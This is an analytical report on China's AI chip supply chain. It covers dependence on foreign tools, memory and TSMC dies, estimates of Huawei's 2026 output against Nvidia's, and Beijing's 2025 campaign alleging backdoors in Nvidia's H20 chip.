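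### Foreign tools, parts and engineers

Chinese factories bought heavily from abroad while they could. An earlier investigation by the House committee found that China spent $38 billion in 2024 on products and services from a group of leading foreign toolmakers, including ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA, an American maker of inspection equipment. It also found that China's share of ASML's DUV sales rose from 26% in 2022 to 70% in 2024. Many of these purchases were legal because the rules restricted certain tools only for certain Chinese chipmakers, so other factories could still buy them.

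The purchases have since become less important to ASML. China provided about 16% of ASML's net sales in the first half of 2026, according to Euronext. But ASML has grown quickly and expects total sales of €43 billion to €45 billion this year. If China's share held at 16%, Chinese customers would still spend about €7 billion. The Netherlands could withhold those sales, although the machines China bought in 2023 and 2024 would keep running.

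Chinese factories can buy most other kinds of tool from domestic suppliers. Chinese equipment made up 35% of their equipment purchases in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures reported by Tom's Hardware. The share passed 40% in etching and deposition. It reached 25% in measurement and inspection but only 18% in lithography, where most Chinese machines are used for older types of chip or for packaging. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required factories adding capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers, so these shares should rise even where the Chinese tool is worse.

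Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, was the world's fifth-largest chip equipment company by 2025 sales, ahead of KLA, and its order book runs into 2027. AMEC, which specialises in etching, increased revenue by more than 30% in 2025. According to one report cited by the House committee, AMEC's etching tool for 5-nanometre chips had entered validation on TSMC's production lines, which would suggest that its quality is close to the foreign standard. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company with links to Huawei, showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing at a trade fair in March 2025. Washington had put it on the Entity List three months earlier.

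SMEE has made much less progress. Its most advanced machine on sale prints 90-nanometre-class features, and it has never deployed the 28-nanometre machine it announced in 2023. *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls lithography China's most stubborn bottleneck and puts SMEE's share of the world market at only 4% even for a simpler type of machine used on older chips. Chinese executives are less confident than the sales figures might suggest. In March 2026, the heads of Naura and the memory maker YMTC, with a co-founder of SMIC, jointly described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

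Chinese factories also partly depend on allied companies to maintain the machines they already have, because complex tools need spare parts, software updates and skilled repairs. The House committee wants Congress to ban such servicing at advanced factories, and a bill called the MATCH Act would do so. A ban would probably reduce output gradually. According to a Financial Times report that the committee cites, Chinese factories have already used second-hand parts and independent engineers to upgrade older ASML machines well enough to keep making 7-nanometre chips. A ban would also be difficult to enforce, because American officials need Chinese permission to inspect a factory and can wait months for a visit.

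Most Chinese chip designers also still use design software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens, although Beijing supports domestic alternatives such as Empyrean. Huawei lost access to the Western programs and has since designed several generations of phone chips with its own software. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of design software to China much more broadly, but lifted the restrictions within two months as part of a trade deal involving rare earths, metals whose supply China dominates. Washington could therefore withhold design software from most of Huawei's Chinese competitors, but Beijing has shown that it can retaliate.

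### The dies that TSMC made

Huawei relied on both SMIC and TSMC for its early AI chips. In October 2024 researchers took apart an Ascend 910B and found a processor die made by TSMC, although American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. Intermediary companies had ordered the dies as if for their own products. IFP estimated in 2025 that more than two million had reached Huawei this way. The House committee says TSMC made nearly three million for one Chinese design firm, which diverted them to Huawei.

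Each Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so two million dies would make about a million chips, matching IFP's estimate of what Huawei's stocks could support. Three million would make 1.5 million chips, minus any that failed in assembly. At Huawei's 2025 rate of about 812,000 AI chips a year, enough dies for a million chips would last about 15 months, or longer if SMIC supplied some of the dies. The stockpiled dies can't be used in the Ascend 950, which has a new, smaller die. Huawei's sales therefore depend much more on SMIC in 2026 than they did in 2024 and early 2025.

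BIS responded to the case in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. When a designer that BIS has not approved orders an advanced processor, the foundry must presume that the processor is a restricted data-centre chip. The foundry can overcome that presumption, for instance, by showing that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The House committee objected that a Chinese designer could stay under that limit and still produce a chip that exceeded the export thresholds for performance.

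A BIS rule in force since 19 November 2026 narrows these options. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule covers foundries and the companies that package and test chips, and that the remaining options depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. A Chinese designer can no longer rely on a low transistor count alone to get its chips made abroad. BIS is accepting comments until January 2027 and could still amend the rule.

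The stricter checks work because TSMC and Samsung have a lot to lose. TSMC faced a possible penalty of $1 billion over the Huawei dies and stopped supplying other customers over similar concerns. The checks also push Chinese designers towards SMIC, where they compete with Huawei for limited capacity. The checks do not affect the dies Huawei already has.

### High-bandwidth memory

Huawei also stockpiled HBM. The US plan to restrict it leaked almost six months before BIS acted in December 2024, and IFP estimates that Huawei used that time to buy more than a year's supply. Wccftech, a hardware news site, reports that the memory came from Samsung and that HBM supply now limits Huawei's AI chip production more than processor supply does.

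CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary memory, is the most likely replacement. It planned to mass-produce HBM3, which its Korean rivals have already moved beyond, in the first half of 2026. But Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company had placed no orders for mass production. CXMT then moved on to HBM3E, a later version that SK Hynix has mass-produced since 2024. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* reported that CXMT was making it in small quantities.

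Making HBM in volume is difficult because each stack contains several memory dies, often eight or twelve, and one bad die or connection can ruin the whole stack. If each layer has a 95% chance of success, 66% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 54% of twelve-layer stacks do. *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid tight domestic market* (Hess, 2026) puts CXMT's yield at 20% to 30%, so the company must start between three and five units for every one it can sell. SK Hynix, with a yield of about 70%, must start about 1.4.

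CXMT is going ahead with HBM3E anyway because Chinese chip designers cannot get enough memory elsewhere. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head are testing CXMT's HBM3E with their processors and could use it in products in 2027, according to The Investor, a Korean business news site. CXMT plans to expand production that year and raised $8.6 billion when it listed in Shanghai in July. But people familiar with the company estimate it is three to five years behind the leaders, and Samsung and SK Hynix have moved on to the next generation, HBM4.

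The lack of EUV machines is a smaller handicap in memory than in processors. Micron made several generations of memory by dividing lines with DUV machines, and its latest process uses EUV for only one layer, according to ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*. CXMT is also improving its ordinary memory, and Ma reported that it announced mass production of its fifth-generation process in September. Its main difficulties in HBM are stacking and low yield, which it can work on without EUV. Allied governments can still slow it down by restricting the other tools it imports. CXMT was still not on the Entity List when the House committee wrote.

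*The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) concluded in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. The latest report, EconoTimes' *CXMT Starts Limited HBM3E Production* (7 December 2026), still described CXMT's output as limited. The House committee cites an older forecast that China would make enough HBM in 2026 for 275,000 Ascend 910C chips, but even that looks optimistic given CXMT's delays.

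Huawei complicates this account because it sells chips with own-brand memory. The Ascend 950PR uses a type called HiBL 1.0, and the 950DT uses a faster one called HiZQ 2.0. Huawei has not said who makes them. A Chinese factory could be producing them in modest numbers, which would mean that China is closer to replacing Korean HBM than CXMT's progress suggests. Or Huawei could be assembling its own stacks from memory dies it bought earlier, which would mean that it is still using up a stock it cannot easily refill.

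TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) reports that Huawei will present an HBM design with twice as many data connections in a given area as the HBM that Samsung and SK Hynix now mass-produce. More connections could raise bandwidth, but Huawei would still need a factory that can build the stacks at a reasonable yield.

### Which inputs can allied governments still withhold?

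The table rates each input by what would happen if allied countries supplied nothing more. "Independent" means Chinese companies could carry on as they do now. "Partly dependent" means they have a working replacement but would lose quality or output. "Dependent" means they have no replacement in volume and could continue only with the machines and stocks they already own.

| Input | Main source now | Chinese replacement | Can allied governments withhold it? | Status |
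|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of 7-nanometre-class processes | SMIC | Already Chinese, and spreading to Hua Hong | No | Independent |
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens; Huawei uses its own | Huawei's programs, Empyrean | Yes, except from Huawei | Partly dependent |
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML | Aishengna, with five machines in testing | New machines, but not those already installed | Dependent |
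| Etching and deposition tools | American, Japanese and Chinese toolmakers | Naura, AMEC and SiCarrier, in wide use | New foreign tools only | Partly dependent |
| Measurement and inspection tools | KLA and other foreign firms | About 25% of purchases | New foreign tools only | Partly dependent |
| Spare parts and servicing | Foreign toolmakers | Independent engineers and second-hand parts | Yes, with gaps | Partly dependent |
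| Immersion photoresist | Mostly Japan | Less than 1% of the market | Yes, and stocks would not last long | Dependent |
| Processor dies | SMIC, plus any remaining TSMC stock | SMIC, using ASML machines | New TSMC dies, but not the stock | Partly dependent |
| HBM | Korean stock, plus Huawei's own brand from an unnamed maker | CXMT, in small quantities | New foreign HBM, but not the stock | Dependent |

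## How much computing power can Chinese suppliers provide?

A shortage of processor dies, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) or packaging can limit how many finished AI chips a company sells. Analysts therefore estimate how many chips each supply would allow and use the lowest number. For Huawei and its Chinese competitors, they focus on processor dies and HBM because packaging is one of China's stronger industries.

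### How analysts estimate output

The number of chips for which a company has enough processors is

processor supply = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip.

The number for which it has enough memory is

memory supply = HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip.

Output is the smaller of the two.

In a hypothetical example, a foundry processes 10,000 wafers a month for a chip that needs two processor dies and eight HBM stacks. Each wafer holds 60 dies, and 40% of them work. In a year the foundry makes 7.2 million dies, of which 2.88 million work, enough for 1.44 million chips. But if the chip company can get only 8 million HBM stacks, it can finish only 1 million chips, and the other 880,000 working dies go into storage. Raising the yield to 60% would provide enough dies for 2.16 million chips but would not increase output, because memory is the limit. Raising the memory supply to 12 million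 stacks would increase output to 1.44 million chips, at which point the supply of working dies becomes the limit.

Real estimates also allow for chips that fail during packaging. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's memory ends up in a working chip.

Memory supply has limited Huawei's AI chip output more than manufacturing capacity has. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC could process at least 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. They calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million Ascend 910C chips that year if it had enough memory. But they expected Chinese factories to make only about 2 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 250,000 to 300,000 chips.

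### Estimates for 2025 to 2027

In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that Huawei's production would equal about 5% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. This case is deliberately generous and assumes that Huawei at least doubles the number of chips it makes each year. The share still falls because McGuire assumed that Nvidia would make 50% more chips each year and that each new generation would be much faster. A median case, with half as many Huawei chips, starts at under 3% and falls to 1%.

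Epoch AI estimated more recently, in September 2026, that Huawei will produce 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of an Nvidia H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each is nearly seven times as fast.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2025 | Huawei chips in 2026 | Huawei chips in 2027 | Share of Nvidia's computing power |
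|---|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, generous case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million | 5%, then 4%, then 2% |
| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million | under 3%, falling to 1% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000, using only Chinese HBM | not given | not given |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | not given | under 4% in 2026; about 1% through 2028 using only Chinese HBM |

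McGuire's generous case was right about the number of chips in 2025, while the median case was half the actual number. The US Commerce Department's forecast was even less accurate. In June 2025 it predicted that all of China would make 200,000 AI chips that year, about a quarter of what Huawei alone produced. That forecast may have been closer to what China could have made on its own, since Huawei used a large stock of foreign dies and memory.

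Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips for 2026 is midway between McGuire's two cases and matches the number Huawei expected to ship, according to the Wall Street Journal. Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's is still close to McGuire's generous case, partly because Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million chips that year, while McGuire assumed 6.75 million. Across Epoch AI's uncertainty range, Huawei produces at most 6% of Nvidia's computing power.

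A March estimate in IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) implies that China could make about 250,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. IFP calculated that one million Nvidia H200s, which are as fast as H100s at arithmetic, would give China about four times as much computing power as it could manufacture at home that year. The two estimates probably differ because most of the chips in Epoch AI's total do not depend on Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

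Huawei shipped about half of all Chinese AI chips in 2025. If its competitors together supplied as much computing power as Huawei in 2026, the Chinese total would still be less than 8% of Nvidia's. DIGITIMES expects Chinese companies to ship 2.12 million high-end AI chips in 2026 and take about 13% of the world market. That share is much higher than Epoch AI's, probably because DIGITIMES counts a slow Chinese chip the same as a fast American one.

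### Where the memory for 1.5 million chips comes from

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by adding up Huawei's sources of memory:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, using slower memory that is not HBM
- 430,000 older 910Cs, using stockpiled foreign HBM
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs, using Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs, using smuggled HBM

The stockpile calculation starts with the 13 million HBM stacks that Chinese companies bought before the American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. By the end of 2025, Huawei had made about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight. Allowing for packaging losses, those chips used about 7.6 million stacks, and the remaining 2.8 million are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds 150,000 to that because smuggled memory had replaced some of the stock in 2025. It calls its smuggling figures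 highly speculative because it inferred them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two companies that distribute Samsung's memory.

Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to make fewer chips in 2026 than in 2025 once the foreign HBM ran out. That forecast now looks much too low, mainly because of the 950PR. They had considered that Huawei might use slower memory, but dismissed such memory as unsuitable for leading language models and for serving them at scale. Huawei found a use for it in prefill, but their objection is still partly right, because half of Huawei's chips this year are poorly suited to decode.

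Their forecast for Chinese HBM, however, was probably too high. The 240,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate need four stacks each, or about 960,000 in total. Even that may be optimistic, because Downing concluded in late November that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume. Without those chips, Huawei would make about 1.26 million in 2026, and their combined computing power would fall from 3.8% of Nvidia's to about 3.3%.

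Small changes in timing also have a large effect when production is growing this fast. SemiAnalysis estimated that CXMT would raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026. Epoch AI assumes that CXMT reaches the higher rate in December 2026 and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters.

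In McGuire's generous case for 2027, Huawei would produce four million 950DTs. These would need at least 16 million HBM stacks, more than Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024. Huawei could reach that number only by using slower memory in many of the chips or by smuggling on a very large scale.

Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease after 2026. It estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei can get from Chinese factories, and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times. Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total computing power at nearly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028. Even if Huawei also smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, which Epoch AI considers implausible, its output would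 be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Huawei does better on memory bandwidth. Using only Chinese HBM, it would ship 1.4% as much total bandwidth as Nvidia in 2026 and 3.2% in 2028. Bandwidth may be the more useful comparison for companies that mainly run finished models.

### Shortages and rising prices

Huawei cannot make enough chips for its customers in China. Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that the 910C had sold out there by late August. Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that in September the company put off selling its AI chips worldwide. According to Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), Eric Xu of Huawei told journalists that Ascend production was still far from meeting domestic demand and urged his suppliers to work faster and make more.

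Chinese AI chip prices have risen sharply. Reuters reported in September that Huawei was quoting more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT card, 20% to 50% more than two months earlier. Cambricon had raised the price of its next chip by 20% to 30%, and MetaX and Iluvatar CoreX had raised prices by similar amounts, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026). The 950DT's new price is close to the price Epoch AI assumes for Nvidia's much faster B300.

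Even the 950PR's price has risen, from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000, according to CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026). If Epoch AI is right that this chip contains no HBM, the pressure on prices extends beyond HBM. Higher prices partly reflect the cost of memory, so they are weaker evidence of unmet demand than long queues are. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at the investment bank Maybank, said that buyers such as DeepSeek were waiting more than a year for the latest chips (Kok, Yew and Ng, *Jensen Huang is back*, 2026). DeepSeek's planned data centre in Inner Mongolia needs at least 160,000 950DTs, half of Epoch AI's estimate for this year's production.

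Processors may also be growing scarce. Ho said that SMIC was running at 98% of its capacity, although that figure probably includes the many older types of chip it makes. Huawei executive Yu Chengdong said more directly, according to Huxiu, that China's advanced factories could not meet the demand for both phone chips and AI chips. Cambricon, which also needs SMIC's wafers, aims to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026 with a yield of only about 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. At that yield it needs twice as many wafers per working chip as it would at 40%, which leaves fewer for Huawei. More HBM would therefore raise Chinese output, but perhaps not by as much as Patel and colleagues expected.

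Chinese companies have made up part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies. IFP had projected that this rented capacity would reach about one million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November requires data centres outside the United States to get a licence before providing Chinese clients with significant computing power. If Chinese companies lost all of this capacity, replacing it would take more than a year of Huawei's production at the 2026 rate.

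Tencent has warned that reduced access could delay a future version of its Hunyuan model, and Alibaba has said it might scale back its long-term plans for data centres. Ho expects start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax to suffer most, because they would have to rent from larger competitors that own chips.

Orders for Nvidia's H200 also indicate demand. According to IFP, Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million by January 2026. Those chips would provide more than twice the computing power that Huawei will produce in 2026, but few have arrived. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report that Beijing withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter from Hong Kong. That shipment would have provided about two-thirds as much computing power as Huawei's 2026 output. Chinese policy is therefore partly responsible for the shortage.

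Forecasters disagree about how long China's shortage of AI chips will last. TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* describes a widening gap between supply and demand. Bernstein expects supply to overtake demand in 2028, according to Aigazine's *China AI chip market*. Chinese suppliers' output would grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $39 billion in 2027 and $91 billion in 2028, while Chinese demand would grow from $37 billion to $69 billion and then $88 billion.

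Bernstein's 2026 figure for the whole industry already looks too low. It is $19 billion, up $3 billion, according to a forum post by gotodistance in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. But Huawei alone expected its AI chip revenue to rise by $4.5 billion, to $12 billion, according to Financial Times figures in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*.

But Bernstein's forecast is in dollars, which are a poor guide to computing power when prices are rising. At the 950DT's September price, $91 billion would buy about 2.4 million cards, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce nearly 100 million H100-equivalents in 2028. Newer Chinese chips should offer more computing power per dollar by then, but supply could still match demand in China simply because high prices had discouraged some buyers.

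### A small share of a very large total

Huawei's share of computing power can fall while its output grows. Its 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 are almost 4% of Nvidia's production, but 1% of Nvidia's production in 2028 would be more, at about a million.

The models a developer can train or run depend on how many chips it has, not on its country's share of world output. In December 2025 McGuire put the largest data centre then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, at the equivalent of about 275,000 H200s. Huawei's 2026 output would be enough for three data centres of that size and would add about a third to China's existing computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts that existing power at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents from a count of chips and 2.8 million from an estimate of workloads, though the close match could be a coincidence. Google alone has about 5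 million, according to Epoch AI.

These figures overstate the computing power Huawei's customers can use, because they are based on each chip's theoretical peak speed. A 910C's peak 16-bit speed is 79% of an H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that the chip performed 60% as well in practice, according to McGuire.

The effect of Huawei's output also depends on who gets the chips. If Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent split all of it equally, each would receive about 220,000 H100-equivalents, fewer than Colossus had in 2025. A developer that received half would have 440,000, enough for a larger data centre than any that existed a year ago.

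## Why did Chinese regulators warn against Nvidia's H20 chip?

In July 2025 the American government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip in China again. Within weeks, Chinese officials were telling companies to avoid it. They said the chip might contain a backdoor but published no evidence of one. They also had commercial and diplomatic reasons to steer buyers away from Nvidia.

### A chip designed to fit the export rules

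Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its chip controls in late 2023. The chip performs 148 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, about half the 4,800 threshold for the most tightly controlled class. But Nvidia kept the memory bandwidth high, so the H20 runs trained models well. Biden administration officials estimated that losing the chip would make running models three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The officials considered restricting the H20 but did not.

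The Trump administration told Nvidia on 9 April 2025 that it would need a licence to export H20 chips to China, and on 14 April that the requirement would last indefinitely, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. Officials feared that Chinese buyers would use the chips in supercomputers. NVIDIA (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter before the rule took effect. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

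The administration reversed course in mid-July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced it during a visit to Beijing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to Chinese deliveries of rare-earth magnets, but China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the H20. Lutnick also told CNBC on 15 July that the aim was for Chinese developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (Rabello, 2025, *Lutnick*). He described the H20 as roughly Nvidia's "fourth best" chip.

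American politicians disagreed about how good the H20 was. President Trump called it "obsolete" and said Huawei already had something comparable. The chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote to Lutnick that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese chipmakers could produce. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C was about five times as fast at 16-bit arithmetic, while the H20 had 25% more memory bandwidth. Chinese companies wanted the H20, and Nvidia ordered 300,000 more from TSMC in late July, according to The Decoder's *China raises security concerns over Nvidia's H20 chips*.

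### The security ministry's warning and the summons

On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, warned on the messaging app WeChat about "electronic spies". Chinascope's *China's Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech 'Backdoors'* (2025) summarises the warning. The ministry wrote that some foreign chips, smart devices and software might be built with backdoors that could let manufacturers switch on cameras and microphones or collect data. It added that attackers could exploit remote maintenance functions and software updates. It advised organisations handling classified information to use Chinese chips and operating systems.

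The ministry's warning is weak evidence of a campaign against Nvidia. It came six days after Lutnick's interview, but it covered foreign technology in general, and cameras and microphones have little to do with a data-centre processor. The ministry often issues such warnings. Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* lists others from 2025 about smart TVs and about card games with "problematic maps".

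Later that week, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which called for exploring location verification on advanced chips to keep them out of "countries of concern". On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia.

The CAC's statement said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently been "exposed", without saying by whom, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The official English version, in Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), describes the problems only as "alleged". The CAC said it was concerned because American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and because unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies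 were mature. It told Nvidia to explain the H20's backdoor risks and submit supporting documents.

The regulator's two grounds were a proposal by lawmakers and experts' descriptions of what Nvidia could do. Neither was a finding about the H20, but some news coverage treated them as findings. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*, for example, presented tracking and shutdown as security problems the regulator had identified in the chips.

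The CAC probably took the claim about experts from Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (May 2025). Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's products, and independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Foster also wanted to prevent chips from starting without a valid export licence, but Reuters reported that this would be harder to build than location checks. The CAC, however, described both tracking and shutdown as mature.

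Nvidia had publicly said that it could not track chips after selling them. Foster and Nvidia could both have been right, because a chip's built-in functions cannot locate it until someone sets up servers to query it.

The table separates the functions that Chinese officials and commentators discussed.

| Function | Proposed in US law by July 2025? | Technically possible? | Shown to exist in the H20? |
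|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Yes, in the Chip Security Act, which Congress had not passed | Yes; Google already tracked chips in its own data centres | No, though experts said Nvidia's chips had some of the building blocks |
| Refusing to start without a licence | Foster had planned to propose it, but the Act did not require it | Yes, but harder to build | No |
| Remote shutdown through a hidden switch | No | In principle | No |
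| Secret data collection | No | In principle, for instance through a software update | No |

No American law required any of these functions in the H20s on sale in 2025. Nvidia or an intelligence agency could have added one secretly, but there is no public evidence that either did. The CAC published no test results, circuits or code. It was more specific the next day, when it accused American intelligence agencies of hacking a Chinese military company. That accusation included when the attack happened, how the hackers got in and how many systems they reached, according to Risky Business' *China with the accusations again*.

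### Nvidia's denial and the Chinese response

Nvidia replied on the day of the summons that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). In that reply, Nvidia did not say whether the chips had the building blocks for location checks, which can work without letting anyone control a chip.

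On 5 August Nvidia published a longer statement in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It was partly aimed at Washington, since it denied that such features existed and also argued against proposals to require them. Nvidia wrote that a kill switch would be a permanent flaw that hackers could exploit, and compared it to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake after the sale. Nvidia distinguished this from optional software that customers control, such as the "find my phone" function.

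Nvidia cited the historical example of the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip encrypted communications but left the government a way to obtain the keys. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government abandoned the project within three years. Nvidia argued that the case showed built-in backdoors weaken security and drive customers away. A Chinese commentary published five days later argued instead that the American government had learned from it to hide its backdoors better.

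Yuyuantiantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published that commentary, *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025). It described several ways to disable an H20. A circuit in the power management module could cut the power after 500 hours of use, or the start-up program could check the chip's location and refuse to run. An update to Nvidia's CUDA software could also activate a hidden function. The commentary added that because Nvidia sold the H20 almost only in China, an attacker could disable the chips without harming anyone else.

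These points concerned what a manufacturer could build. The Chinese authors also cited a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which noted that leading chips already had many of the functions needed for government controls. The report had suggested relaxing export rules for companies that added such controls, so the Chinese authors found the H20's approval suspicious. But Nvidia already had unsold H20s when the April ban took effect. A deal in July could not have changed the circuits in those chips, although it could have changed later software.

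Besides raising concerns about backdoors, the article called the H20 outdated and inefficient, at 0.37 trillion calculations a second per watt, below China's energy-saving standard of 0.5. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy a chip that was "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor secure".

An earlier commentary, "How can I trust you, Nvidia?", attracted more attention because news organisations around the world attributed it to People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper. But China Media Project, which studies Chinese state media, found that the newspaper never printed it. Meng Fanzhe, one of the paper's commentators, had posted it on WeChat in a chatty style, with a video. The post was still official, but it did not carry the leadership's authority, as a signed editorial would have. It let state media pressure Nvidia without committing Beijing to a ban.

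Nvidia could not easily provide the "convincing security proofs" that Meng demanded. Liu Xinran, a security researcher in Beijing, told the Chinese-language Global Times that much of the H20's design was secret and its main software was closed, so outsiders could not verify it quickly. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said American intelligence could plant a backdoor without the manufacturer's help. These are real difficulties for any buyer. They also meant that regulators could maintain the accusation without finding a backdoor, because failing to find one would not prove that none existed.

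### The advice to buyers

Bloomberg reported in Advisor Perspectives on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices over several weeks discouraging use of the H20. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, including work by private companies, but it was not an outright ban. Nvidia replied that the H20 was not meant for government infrastructure and that China had enough domestic chips for that.

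In some of the letters, regulators asked companies why they bought H20s instead of Chinese chips, whether those purchases were necessary, and whether they had found any security problems. Regulators would have had less reason to ask about security problems if they already had proof of a backdoor. The other two questions suggest that they also wanted to know how far Chinese chips could replace the H20.

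Later in August, the CAC told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop placing new H20 orders until it had finished a national security review, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, asked companies not to buy any Nvidia chips. Both agencies gave these instructions informally. Further restrictions followed from September.

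### How a summons differs from a failed review

Under Chinese law, regulators use a summons to demand explanations and corrections, not to impose a penalty. The CAC relied on three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information, that let officials summon a company when they discover a significant risk. The main provisions address companies that run networks or process data, so they are an awkward fit for a chip seller. Another article of the Cybersecurity Law covers product defects. If a company refuses to fix a defect, or the defect causes harm, the maximum fine is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), according to Geopolitechs. That is a tiny fraction of the H20's quarterly sales.

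A formal cybersecurity review can lead to much more serious restrictions. Thirteen government departments take part, and the CAC's review office needs approval from a senior Party commission to open a case on the government's own initiative. Reviewers consider whether a product would let a foreign government control important systems. WilmerHale's *China Launches Cybersecurity Review Against Micron* (2023) explains that they also consider whether politics, diplomacy or trade disputes could interrupt the product's supply. A product can therefore fail without containing a backdoor, and the H20 would have been vulnerable on supply grounds alone because the United States had cut off its supply in April.

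The CAC opened such a review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. It barred operators of critical infrastructure, which can include telecoms, transport and finance companies, from buying Micron's products. The regulator cited "serious network security risks" but did not describe them or name the products affected, according to Reuters' *China fails Micron's products in security review, bars some purchases*. The US Commerce Department said the claims had "no basis in fact".

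Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies expected little damage, since most of Micron's Chinese customers made phones and computers. They underestimated the effect on its server business. Private companies that the ban did not cover also became cautious. In October 2025, people briefed on the matter said that Micron would stop supplying data centres in China because the business had never recovered, but would continue to sell to carmakers and phone companies. Chinascope (2025) reports that mainland China's share of Micron's revenue fell from 14% in 2023 to 7.1% in 2025, though faster growth elsewhere could explain part of that.

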